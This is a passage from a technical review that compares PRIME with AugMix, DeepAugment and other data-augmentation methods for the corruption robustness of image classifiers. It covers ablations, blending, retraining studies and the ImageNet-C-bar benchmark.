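It is unclear whether this difference matters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that mCE on ImageNet changed little when they varied AugMix's settings, including the number and length of the chains and the parameter that controls the mixing weights. But their mixing distribution is symmetric, so the original image keeps an average weight of 1/2 at every value of that parameter.

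### What each primitive adds

To measure what each primitive contributes, Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet-100 with every combination of the three, without the JSD loss. The table shows the percentage of corrupted images classified correctly, overall and for each group of corruptions.

| Primitives | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
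|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| Filters | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 |
| Warps | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Color maps | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 |
| Filters and warps | 64.5 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 73.9 |
| Filters and color maps | 67.5 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 74.2 |
| Warps and color maps | 63.3 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 67.8 |
| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 |

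Filters contribute the most. Alone they add 14.4 percentage points, enough to take the network past the 60.7% that AugMix reaches with nine operations and the JSD loss. In the results Modas and colleagues report, filters help much more against noise (from 27.3% to 60.7%) than against blur, weather and digital corruptions, although they describe the benefit as mainly against those three. A plausible reason for the gain on noise is that random filters keep changing the strength of fine detail, so the network learns to rely on it less.

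Color maps alone raise accuracy by 10.2 points, mostly on noise, while accuracy on weather slips from 54.8% to 54.4%. Their effect is even narrower when they are added to filters, where they raise accuracy on noise by 16.5 points but change it by 1.3 points or less on each of the other groups, with a loss on weather. On ImageNet, color maps therefore serve largely as a substitute for training on noise, as expected from the grain they produce.

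Warps help most with blur, where they do slightly better than filters. They add 4.1 points overall when used alone, but only 1.3 on top of the other two primitives and 0.4 on top of filters. The table does not show how much results vary between training runs, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

The three primitives' separate gains sum to 28.7 points, but using them together adds 19.1, so the gains overlap considerably. Each primitive still adds something to the other two. Modas and colleagues conclude that the best results require all three. This is true of the overall average, but filters and warps without color maps do best on weather corruptions.

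More than half of the total gain comes from noise, which accounts for only three of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy rises by 51.5 points on noise and by an average of about 11 points on the other 12 corruptions. An 11-point gain is still large, but the overall gain depends heavily on noise, where the untreated network performed very badly.

The ablation may also slightly understate what each primitive can do alone. If the experiment simply removed the other primitives from the list of options, training with filters alone would have used the identity half of the time instead of a quarter. One chain in eight would then have changed nothing, making the training images milder as well as less varied.

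Adding the JSD loss to all three primitives raises corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 68.8% to 71.6%. On full ImageNet the gain is smaller, from 55.0% to 56.4%, according to *PRIME augmentations*, the method's code repository (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2022). Clean accuracy falls by 1.2 points on ImageNet-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

### What blending adds

Modas and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on particular corruptions to mixing, because blended images can look like the test corruptions. They support this with pairs of pictures in which the average of two differently warped copies looks like zoom blur, and a color-mapped copy blended with the original looks like shot noise. Their supplement adds pairs in which the original plus one filtered copy resembles frost, the original plus two filtered copies resembles fog, and a filtered copy plus a color-mapped one resembles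 snow. AugMix also produces some look-alikes, such as an image averaged with two shifted copies of itself, which resembles defocus blur.

Averaging several displaced copies of a photograph blurs it, because each pixel becomes an average of nearby pixels. Blending warps that push the content outward from the center by different amounts has an effect similar to zoom blur, which smears the content outward.

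For filters and color maps, blending adds less than the pictures suggest. Suppose each chain consists of a single filter with random part $\omega'_i$. Convolution is linear, so without clipping the blend is

$$\tilde{x} = x * \left(\delta + \lambda_1\omega'_1 + \lambda_2\omega'_2 + \lambda_3\omega'_3\right)$$

A blend of random filters is another random filter, and with PRIME's weights its random part is typically a little over half as strong as that of a single filter. A blend of color maps is likewise another, weaker color map. A single color map already produces the grain, and blending makes it fainter. Only the warps gain a new kind of distortion, because an average of two warped images is generally not a warp of the original.

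If the program clips the extreme values that PRIME's strongest filters produce, a copy can turn almost entirely white, which would make it useless as a training image by itself. When that copy makes up 40% of a blend, black areas rise to 0.40 while white areas stay at 1.00. This produces a pale, low-contrast version of the photograph, which would explain the resemblance to fog. Blending may therefore be most important for making such copies usable.

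Modas and colleagues also measured the resemblance to test corruptions. They used SimCLRv2, a neural network that represents each image as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and took the distance between two embeddings as a stand-in for visual similarity. They picked 1,000 ImageNet training images at random, made all 75 corrupted versions of each, and generated 100 augmented versions with each method. For every corrupted version they found the closest of the 100 augmented ones, and then averaged these smallest distances:

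$$D = \frac{1}{1000 \times 75}\sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{c=1}^{75}\;\min_{t \le 100}\left\{1 - \cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_n^c),\, \phi(\tilde{x}_n^t)\big)\right\}$$

In the formula, $\phi$ gives the embedding, and $\hat{x}_n^c$ and $\tilde{x}_n^t$ are corrupted version $c$ and augmented version $t$ of image $n$. The distance uses the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. All values in the table are in thousandths.

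| Training images | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25.38 | 0.33 | 6.44 | 17.44 |
| AugMix without mixing | 20.57 | 0.17 | 3.56 | 10.71 |
| AugMix | 17.48 | 0.11 | 2.61 | 8.37 |
| PRIME without mixing | 10.61 | 0.04 | 1.88 | 7.11 |
| PRIME | 7.71 | 0.08 | 1.61 | 5.76 |

Mixing lowers the mean distance to the corruptions by about 3 for both AugMix and PRIME. Replacing AugMix's operations with PRIME's primitives lowers it by about 10, with or without mixing, so by this measure the choice of transformations matters about three times as much as mixing. PRIME without mixing is much closer to the corruptions than AugMix with mixing.

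Mixing helps most with the corruptions that are hardest to match, but it does not bring every augmented image closer to the corrupted one. At the 5th percentile, where the two images nearly match, mixing doubles PRIME's distance. Modas and colleagues call the difference insignificant because it is only a few hundred-thousandths, but the distances themselves are just as small there. Perhaps a single chain sometimes reproduces a corruption almost exactly, and blending in the other copies spoils the match.

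The measure also rewards variety. It counts only the best of 100 attempts, so a method that produces widely varied images can score well even if 99 of them resemble no corruption. This is relevant to training because a network that trains for 100 epochs sees about 100 versions of each picture. However, the score doesn't measure how much the network learns from one close match.

A method's accuracy on a corruption only loosely follows how closely its augmented images resemble that corruption. On ImageNet-100, with the JSD loss for both methods, PRIME scores 66.3% on frosted-glass blur and AugMix 53.3%, which fits the resemblance Modas and colleagues illustrate between PRIME's blended warps and glass blur. They also find that AugMix's nearest images look more like the blurs than PRIME's do, and AugMix scores higher on the other three blurs. But one of those three is zoom blur, where AugMix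 scores 71.0% and PRIME 68.2%, even though Modas and colleagues consider zoom blur indistinguishable from PRIME's blended warps. AugMix also leads on fog, by 60.2% to 57.2%.

Soklaski and colleagues added brightness, color, contrast and sharpness changes to AugMix. Some of these changes overlap directly with the test corruptions, yet average error on CIFAR-10-C stayed at 10.9%, and on CIFAR-100-C it fell only from 36.3% to 35.5%. Training on images that resemble a test corruption evidently helps little when the existing augmentations already prepare the network for it.

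The PRIME ablation never removes blending, so the closest evidence of what blending contributes comes from AugMix, by Hendrycks and colleagues. On CIFAR-100-C, random chains alone reduced the error from 53.3% to 43.6%, and blending reduced it further to 39.8%. With the JSD loss, blending reduced the error from 40.8% to 35.9%. The gains from blending on CIFAR-10-C were similar, at about four points.

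Blending therefore improves accuracy in AugMix, though less than the random operations do. It might matter more in PRIME, whose filters can damage an image much more than a rotation can. But more blending can also reduce accuracy. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with Mixup, which averages different photographs, the error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. Their ablation does not show whether the benefit of blending comes from averaging several altered copies or from keeping some of the original image.

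### Flat minima

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) explain the benefit of augmentation without referring to particular corruptions. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, while at a sharp one they raise it quickly. Many researchers associate flat minima with better performance on new data.

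The argument starts from the idea that changing the image can have the same effect on the output as changing the network's weights. For example, if a network only multiplies its input by a weight of 2, an input of 4 gives 8. Raising the input to 4.1 gives 8.2, and so does raising the weight to 2.05. Yoo and Yoon prove more generally that every small change to the input has a matching change to the weights, with a limit on its size. If a network gives the right answer for every image within some distance of a training image, it must therefore also tolerate a certain range of changes to its weights.

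The resulting bound on the error under changed conditions has three parts: the error on the augmented training images, a term for how much the test data differ from the training data, and a term that shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider region around each image. The proof assumes that the augmentation can produce every image within that region.

Real augmentations don't satisfy this assumption. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, while AugMix varies it with perhaps a dozen random ones, such as angles and blending weights, so it can produce only a small fraction of the nearby images. The experiments therefore test the looser idea that methods which often produce images close to the original make networks more robust.

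The results partly support a link between producing images close to the original and lower error on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon found that 9.9% of AugMix images were within a distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 0.01% for DeepAugment and none for StyleAug, which changes an image's style with a neural network. AugMix reduced the error on corrupted images from 59.1% to 42.6%, while the other two increased it. On ImageNet, DeepAugment does produce nearby images, and it reduced the error from 69.4% to 56.7%.

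But closeness is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. Only 0.12% of images from PixMix, a method that blends other pictures into the original, lay within that distance on CIFAR-100, yet PixMix had the lowest error, at 35.1%. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had almost the same share of nearby images, and AugMix improved the error by just 0.03 points. These figures contradict Yoo and Yoon's claim that denser coverage brings a larger benefit. Their measures of flatness also give conflicting results. DeepAugment produced the flattest minimum on CIFAR-100 by one measure, although it made the network less robust there.

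Yoo and Yoon did not test PRIME, but their account could explain why keeping some of the original image in the blend is useful, since that moves training images closer to the original. It explains less well why PRIME outperforms AugMix. AugMix gives the original twice as much weight on average and produces far more nearly clean blends, yet on ImageNet-100 it reaches 60.7% accuracy on corrupted images with the JSD loss, while PRIME reaches 68.8% without it. The kind of distortion seems to matter more here than closeness to the original, though nobody measured the flatness of a PRIME-trained network in these experiments.

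## Do simple random transformations match more complex pipelines?

PRIME alone scores higher on corrupted images than AugMix or DeepAugment alone. AugMix and DeepAugment combined score higher than PRIME, but DeepAugment combined with PRIME scores highest. Modas and colleagues found this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 and a ResNet-50 on full ImageNet, with 100 epochs per run.

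### The original comparison

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, and mCE for full ImageNet.

| Training | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | ImageNet mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 49.7 | 76.1 | 39.2 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 88.7 | 60.7 | 77.5 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 86.3 | 67.7 | 76.7 | 52.6 | 60.4 |
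| PRIME | 85.9 | 71.6 | 77.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 86.5 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 84.9 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

(Modas and colleagues' main table has 38.1% for the ordinary ImageNet model on corrupted images, but their results for the individual corruptions average about 39.2%, the figure they give elsewhere.)

On corrupted ImageNet images, PRIME beats AugMix by 6.7 percentage points and DeepAugment by 2.4, but AugMix and DeepAugment combined beat PRIME by 3.1. Replacing AugMix with PRIME in that combination adds 1.8 points. The ranking is the same on ImageNet-100.

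The highest score in the table still requires DeepAugment, the more complicated method. Adding it to PRIME raises corruption accuracy on ImageNet by 4.9 points, so it contributes something that PRIME's filters, warps and color maps don't. Adding it to AugMix raises accuracy by 9.8 points, which suggests that PRIME already supplies part of what DeepAugment offers.

On the CIFAR datasets, Modas and colleagues compared PRIME only with AugMix. PRIME reaches 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C against AugMix's 88.6%, and 68.2% on CIFAR-100-C against 64.9%. The CIFAR-10-C margin looks small partly because few errors remain, but PRIME removes roughly a tenth of AugMix's errors on both datasets. On clean CIFAR-10 images, PRIME is one point less accurate than AugMix, at 94.2% against 95.2%.

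### Noise, blur and severity

Averaging the ImageNet results within each group of corruptions gives a less uniform picture.

| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.7 | 35.1 | 46.0 | 45.6 |
| AugMix | 39.8 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepAugment | 55.9 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| PRIME | 61.1 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 59.4 | 54.6 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
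| DeepAugment and PRIME | 67.1 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 63.8 |

PRIME's largest advantage is on noise, where it leads AugMix by 21 points. Without the three noise corruptions, its overall lead over AugMix shrinks from 6.7 points to about 3, and its lead over DeepAugment from 2.4 to 1.6. DeepAugment with PRIME beats DeepAugment with AugMix by 1.8 points when noise is included, but by only 0.4 when it is excluded.

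PRIME's color maps create grain on ImageNet images, and someone who thinks this is too close to training on noise could reasonably discount the noise results. Without those results, PRIME would still modestly outperform each single method, but combining it with DeepAugment would help barely more than combining AugMix with DeepAugment.

The CIFAR results suggest that grain is at most part of the explanation. PRIME's color maps are too smooth to produce grain on CIFAR, yet PRIME beats AugMix on Gaussian noise by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.3 on CIFAR-100. The random filters are the most likely cause, since they gave a large gain on noise when Modas and colleagues used them alone on ImageNet-100.

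PRIME's advantage over AugMix on CIFAR-10 comes from four of the fifteen corruptions. It leads by 2.8 to 7.6 points on each of the three kinds of noise and on frosted-glass blur, while AugMix leads by an average of 0.2 points on the other eleven. Modas and colleagues write that AugMix does slightly better on impulse noise, but in their results PRIME scores 88.6% and AugMix 85.8%.

Blur is PRIME's main weakness. On ImageNet, AugMix correctly classifies 53.5% of images with motion blur, while PRIME classifies 48.4%. AugMix also does better on zoom blur (49.0% to 46.0%), and the two are level on defocus blur. PRIME does better on frosted glass blur (39.0% to 34.9%). PRIME trails DeepAugment by 4.1 points on defocus blur and 6.0 on pixelation, but leads it by 6.5 on zoom blur.

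PRIME still trails AugMix on motion blur when each is combined with DeepAugment, with 54.3% accuracy against 61.1%. An engineer whose camera sits on a moving vehicle might therefore prefer DeepAugment with AugMix, even though its average accuracy is lower. AugMix's advantage is unsurprising because it blends shifted and sheared copies of each photograph, which produces something close to motion blur.

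PRIME helps most when the corruption is severe. At the mildest of the five severities on ImageNet, it scores 68.9% and DeepAugment 69.0%. At the highest severity, PRIME scores 37.6%, DeepAugment 32.1% and AugMix 26.5%. On CIFAR-10, PRIME is 0.3 points behind AugMix at the mildest severity and 3.9 points ahead at the highest.

One possible reason is that PRIME trains on heavily distorted images, which keep less of the original photograph than AugMix's images do. The experiments don't test this explanation, but they suggest the choice between PRIME and DeepAugment matters little for mildly degraded photographs.

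### Adjusting the network to a few corrupted images

Modas and colleagues also tested PRIME with a technique that adjusts a trained network to the corruption in its current inputs. ResNets contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide by a standard deviation, using values stored during training. Fog or noise shifts the signals, so the stored values no longer match them.

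The remedy is to estimate new values from a few corrupted images and average them with the old ones:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,z_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,z_t$$

Here $z_s$ is the value from training, $z_t$ is the value measured on $n$ corrupted images, and $N$ controls the weight given to the training value. With $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, that weight is two thirds. If a signal averaged 0.50 in training and averages 0.80 on eight foggy images, the layer now subtracts 0.60. The images need no labels, and the network's other weights stay the same.

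Using eight images raises PRIME's accuracy on ImageNet-100's corrupted images from 71.6% to 75.3%. It raises DeepAugment's slightly more, from 67.7% to 72.7%, which reduces PRIME's lead from 3.9 points to 2.6.

Completely replacing the stored values using 400 corrupted images raises AugMix from 60.7% to 73.0%, which is higher than unadjusted PRIME. When enough corrupted images are available in advance, this simple correction can matter as much as the choice of augmentation.

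Such images aren't always available. A fixed camera in fog soon collects eight foggy pictures, but a website that receives photos from many people may get a different kind of damage in each one. Comparing an adjusted network with an unadjusted one would also be unfair, because the adjusted network has used information about the test conditions.

### How equal were the conditions?

The JSD loss, which penalizes inconsistent predictions on altered copies of one image, complicates the comparison between PRIME and AugMix. Both used it on the CIFAR sets and ImageNet-100, but on full ImageNet, PRIME omitted it to save computation while AugMix kept it. If anything, this put PRIME at a disadvantage, since the loss raised its corruption accuracy by 2.8 points on ImageNet-100.

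The JSD loss probably contributed to PRIME's 3.9-point lead over DeepAugment in the main ImageNet-100 comparison, since DeepAugment apparently trained without it. Without the loss, PRIME scores 68.8%, just 1.1 points above DeepAugment, so most of the lead may come from the loss rather than PRIME's transformations.

Modas and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much a lead of one or two points means. Yang and colleagues repeated one of their ImageNet experiments eight times with a ResNet-18, using different random starting points. Corruption accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, while clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%. Their method changes the network's filters at random, so its results may vary more than PRIME's. Even so, PRIME's lead over AugMix on ImageNet looks secure, though its lead over DeepAugment looks less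 so.

The ImageNet models also differed in how their training began. For PRIME, Modas and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already fully trained on ordinary photographs and continued its training with PRIME (fine-tuning). They took the ordinary, AugMix and DeepAugment models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers.

PRIME's ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 77.0%, against 76.1% for the ordinary model, but it also had much more training, so the gain may not come from PRIME's different training images. On ImageNet-100, where PRIME had no extra training, it lowered clean accuracy from 88.0% to 87.1% without the JSD loss and to 85.9% with it.

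Fine-tuning matters less for the comparison with DeepAugment, because Modas and colleagues copied the procedure from the DeepAugment paper.

### Retraining from scratch

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024) tested PRIME independently in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*. They mainly studied AFA, a method that adds waves to training images, but retrained PRIME from scratch for a fair comparison. They trained ResNets on ImageNet for 90 epochs with the same settings for every method, and also trained a CCT, a compact transformer that uses both convolution and attention.

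Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9 / 32.9 | 75.6 / 39.2 | 76.4 / 43.9 |
| AugMix | 65.2 / 31.5 | 74.7 / 43.4 | 76.1 / 47.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 68.9 / 36.9 | 75.9 / 43.4 | 77.1 / 50.2 |
| PRIME | 66.0 / 43.6 | 72.1 / 49.2 | 73.6 / 54.1 |

AugMix used the JSD loss on the two ResNets but not on the CCT, and PRIME never used it. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen standard operation, such as a rotation or contrast change, at a random strength. Some of its operations overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, so its scores may overstate its robustness.

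PRIME is more robust than AugMix and TrivialAugment on all three networks. On the ResNet-50 it leads both by 5.8 points, close to its 6.7-point lead over AugMix in the original comparison. The CCT models all trained with Mixup and CutMix as well, two common augmentations that combine different photographs, and PRIME still added 10.2 points of corruption accuracy to the ordinary model.

PRIME's 12.1-point lead over AugMix on the ResNet-18 probably exaggerates its advantage. AugMix did worse there than ordinary training, which suggests that the JSD loss suits the small network poorly. When Vaish and colleagues combined AugMix with AFA on this network, leaving out the JSD loss raised corruption accuracy by 4.3 points.

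PRIME's apparent gain in clean accuracy becomes a loss of 3.5 points on the ResNet-50, 2.9 on the ResNet-18 and 2.8 on the CCT. Someone who trains a network from scratch with PRIME on this schedule should expect lower accuracy on clean photographs.

The two studies also report different absolute scores for PRIME and AugMix. PRIME's ResNet-50 scores 55.0% on corrupted images after fine-tuning but 49.2% after training from scratch. AugMix falls similarly, from 48.3% in the published model to 43.4% in the retrained one, though the ordinary network scores 39.2% in both.

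Training time may explain part of this. The published AugMix model trained for 180 epochs, twice as long as the retrained one. Yang and colleagues separately trained a model with AugMix for 90 epochs and got an mCE of 72.8, much closer to Vaish and colleagues' 72.0 than to the published model's 65.3. Networks probably need longer to learn from strongly varied images than from ordinary ones. But when Modas and colleagues trained PRIME for 50% longer on ImageNet-100, corruption accuracy rose by only 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 0.2.

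Starting from a trained network may itself help. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, fine-tuned ResNet-50s for 50 epochs and repeated each experiment five times. The clean error was 25.8% with ordinary images and 23.8% with AugMix and the JSD loss. In the from-scratch experiment by Vaish and colleagues, the same combination slightly reduced clean accuracy. Perhaps a network that already recognizes ordinary photographs can benefit from training on altered ones without getting worse at recognizing the ordinary ones.

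Whether PRIME raises or lowers clean accuracy depends on the training procedure, and none of these studies ran the experiment that would explain why. Modas and colleagues' procedure differs from Vaish and colleagues' in its starting point, total length and learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the network's weights. The peak rate was 0.01 in fine-tuning and 0.1 in training from scratch. A controlled experiment would vary the three factors one at a time, and would also fine-tune an ordinary network for another 100 epochs without PRIME.

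Vaish and colleagues also left DeepAugment out of their retraining. Their results independently support PRIME's advantage over AugMix, but the evidence for its smaller advantage over DeepAugment comes from the original paper.

### Smaller datasets and a harder rival

Vaish and colleagues also retrained PRIME on smaller images. Their ResNet-18 scored 89.8% on CIFAR-10-C, the same as in the original paper, even though they trained it without the JSD loss this time. AugMix scored 86.5% with the loss. PRIME's lead grew from 1.2 points to 3.3 because AugMix scored lower than in the original paper, which shows how much these margins depend on how the baseline is trained. On CIFAR-100-C, PRIME scored 66.2% to AugMix's 61.6%, but its clean accuracy was 3.2 points lower.

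Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, offers a better-matched comparison because PRIME and AugMix were both tested with and without the JSD loss. Without it, PRIME scored 39.7% on corrupted images and AugMix 36.3%. With it, PRIME rose to 41.2% while AugMix stayed at 36.3%, so the loss can't explain PRIME's advantage here. Clean accuracy across the four combinations was within two points.

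The same experiments include AugMax, a more complex method based on AugMix. AugMax adjusts the blend of transformed images step by step to maximize the network's loss, instead of choosing the blend at random, so it needs much more computation. It is therefore a good test of whether searching for difficult training images works better than generating varied ones at random.

| Corrupted test set, ResNet-18 | AugMax | PRIME |
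|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 90.4 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 36.5 | 43.6 |

AugMax is the better choice on CIFAR, where it matches PRIME on corrupted images and its clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points higher on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, PRIME is 7.1 points ahead on corrupted images and only half a point behind on clean ones. AugMax searches among AugMix's operations, so it can't produce distortions outside their range. On large photographs, PRIME's wider range seems to matter more than AugMax's search for hard examples. The JSD loss may also have lowered AugMax's accuracy on the ImageNet ResNet-18, as it seems to have done with AugMix.

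PRIME also outperformed APR-SP, a more complex method that alters the amplitudes of an image's Fourier components. A ResNet-50 trained with APR-SP scored 42.9% on ImageNet-C, 6.3 points below one trained with PRIME, and their accuracy on clean images was almost the same.

### Newer methods and training recipes

Recent papers still commonly use AugMix as a baseline, but they often omit PRIME. Yang and colleagues cite PRIME without running it, and Wiemann and colleagues compare their method with AugMix and three others, but not PRIME. Comparing PRIME with newer methods therefore means using results from different papers. This is reasonably safe for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, because Modas, Vaish, Yang and their colleagues all report an mCE of 76.7 for the ordinary network.

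| Training of a ResNet-50 | Results from | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, 90 epochs | Yang and colleagues | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| TrivialAugment, 90 epochs | Yang and colleagues | 76.7 | 70.3 |
| Modern recipe, 600 epochs | Yang and colleagues | 80.7 | 66.5 |
| PRIME, 90 epochs from scratch | Vaish and colleagues | 72.1 | 64.9 |
| Modern recipe with Suppress and Diversify | Yang and colleagues | 79.5 | 61.5 |
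| PRIME, fine-tuned | Modas and colleagues | 77.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | Modas and colleagues | 75.5 | 51.3 |

The modern recipe is also a complex pipeline, combining TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and the random erasing of image patches with several changes to the training procedure. Yet PRIME has a slightly lower mCE after less than a sixth as many epochs. On clean images, the recipe is 8.6 points more accurate than PRIME trained from scratch and 3.7 points more accurate than the fine-tuned version. General improvements in training have raised clean accuracy, but methods aimed at corruption are still useful.

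Suppress and Diversify, Yang and colleagues' own method, changes the network instead of the images. Early in training, it keeps the first-layer filters whose output changes least under corruption and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of those it kept. Adding it to the modern recipe lowers mCE by 5.0 and clean accuracy by 1.2 points. This is a better balance than training with PRIME from scratch achieves, though the fine-tuned PRIME model has a lower mCE.

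Yang and colleagues also list nine other methods for making networks robust, some with results taken from the original papers. These score between 37.5% and 43.3% on ImageNet-C, against a baseline of 39.2%. Suppress and Diversify reaches 46.3% with strong augmentation. PRIME scores higher than all of them, reaching 49.2% when trained from scratch. Most of these methods change the network's design or its weight updates, so they might be combined with PRIME.

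A newer network can improve robustness as much as a special training method. ConvNeXt-base, trained with a modern recipe and without PRIME, has a lower mCE than the fine-tuned PRIME ResNet-50 (53.6 against 57.5) and is 7 points more accurate on clean images. It is also a much larger network, so the comparison doesn't show that its augmentation is better than PRIME. But for an engineer who can choose the network, that choice is worth considering first. The CCT results suggest that PRIME could still help a newer design, although they come from a far smaller model.

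On CIFAR, more elaborate pipelines now score higher. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, report 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with PRIME's original results of 89.8% and 68.2%. Their method adds a million artificial images from a generative model, gives many training images the style of a painting, and applies TrivialAugment.

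This is the clearest case of a complex pipeline outscoring PRIME, but the two had very different resources. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the artificial set is twenty times larger. The style-transfer network was also trained with ImageNet data, and Siedel and colleagues worked mainly with a WideResNet, not the ResNet-18 used for PRIME. The higher scores could come from the extra images, the painting styles, TrivialAugment or the different network. They did not include PRIME in their comparison.

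Siedel and colleagues name NoisyMix as the leading method for corrupted CIFAR images on RobustBench. NoisyMix uses no artificial images. It combines AugMix and the JSD loss with noise and blends of different photographs, both at the input and inside the network. Its ranking suggests that adding components to AugMix can still improve robustness on small images. Because it trains with noise, its results on the noise corruptions call for the same caution as PRIME's on ImageNet.

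## Does the robustness extend beyond the familiar benchmark?

PRIME's training images resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions more closely than AugMix's do, according to the embedding measure of Modas and colleagues. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this resemblance explains much of the success of data augmentation. If so, a method could do well on the familiar corruptions but much worse on new ones.

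### How resemblance predicts success

Mintun and colleagues began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each on images altered by a single type of standard operation, and overlaid several altered copies of each image as in AugMix. They tested the networks on motion blur, which was excluded from training. Geometric operations such as shifts improved accuracy considerably, but color operations didn't help. Overlaid shifted copies look blurred, so the networks trained on them had already seen something like motion blur.

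To measure resemblance, they took each image's embedding, $\hat f(x)$, from the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network. A transformation $t$ changes the embedding, and the average change over a sample of images describes the transformation:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are similar if these averages are close together, even if they alter individual pixels in different ways.

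Comparing a corruption with the average of an augmentation method's transformations can be misleading, because individual transformations may be much closer to the corruption. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and a corruption changed them by (4, 0). If a method produces changes of (0, 3), (0, -3) and (3, 0) equally often, their average is (1, 0), which is 3 units from the corruption, even though (3, 0) is only 1 unit away.

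The closest transformation turns out to matter more. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. They therefore defined the minimal sample distance, which is the distance from the average version of a corruption to the closest of many sampled augmentations:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

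Here $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations and $c$ ranges over random versions of the corruption.

They tested this measure on all 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

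Another experiment supports the idea that resemblance itself improves accuracy. AugMix normally draws about 5 million different transformations. Mintun and colleagues replaced them with a fixed set of about 100, chosen for their closeness to the test corruptions, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point. When they chose the most distant transformations instead, accuracy fell by about five points. A network apparently needs only occasional examples that resemble a corruption, so a method can cover many kinds of distortion without losing much accuracy on any one of them. This favors broad methods such as PRIME.

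### A test set of unfamiliar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, and sampled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each. They kept only the candidates on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. They measured each new corruption's distance to the nearest one in ImageNet-C and selected the ten that contributed most to the distance between the sets. They fixed this procedure before seeing how augmentation methods performed.

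The resulting set includes scattered dark pixels (blue noise sample), bright and dark sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and distortion like that seen through rippling water (caustic refraction). Two corruptions add regular waves, either straight or in concentric rings. The other three (brown, Perlin and plasma noise) add random patterns.

The table gives their accuracies for a ResNet-50. AutoAugment uses a learned selection of standard operations, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and Stylized-ImageNet gives photographs the textures of paintings.

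| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| AutoAugment | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 47.6 | 44.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 50.7 | 43.4 |
| AugMix | 50.8 | 47.6 |
| DeepAugment | 53.4 | 49.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 59.0 | 51.7 |

Every augmentation method scored lower on the new set, while the ordinary network scored about the same on both. Patch Gaussian's gain over ordinary training fell from 8.8 points to 1.1, and AugMix's fell from 8.9 to 5.3. Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. Three scored higher on the new set and two slightly lower, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

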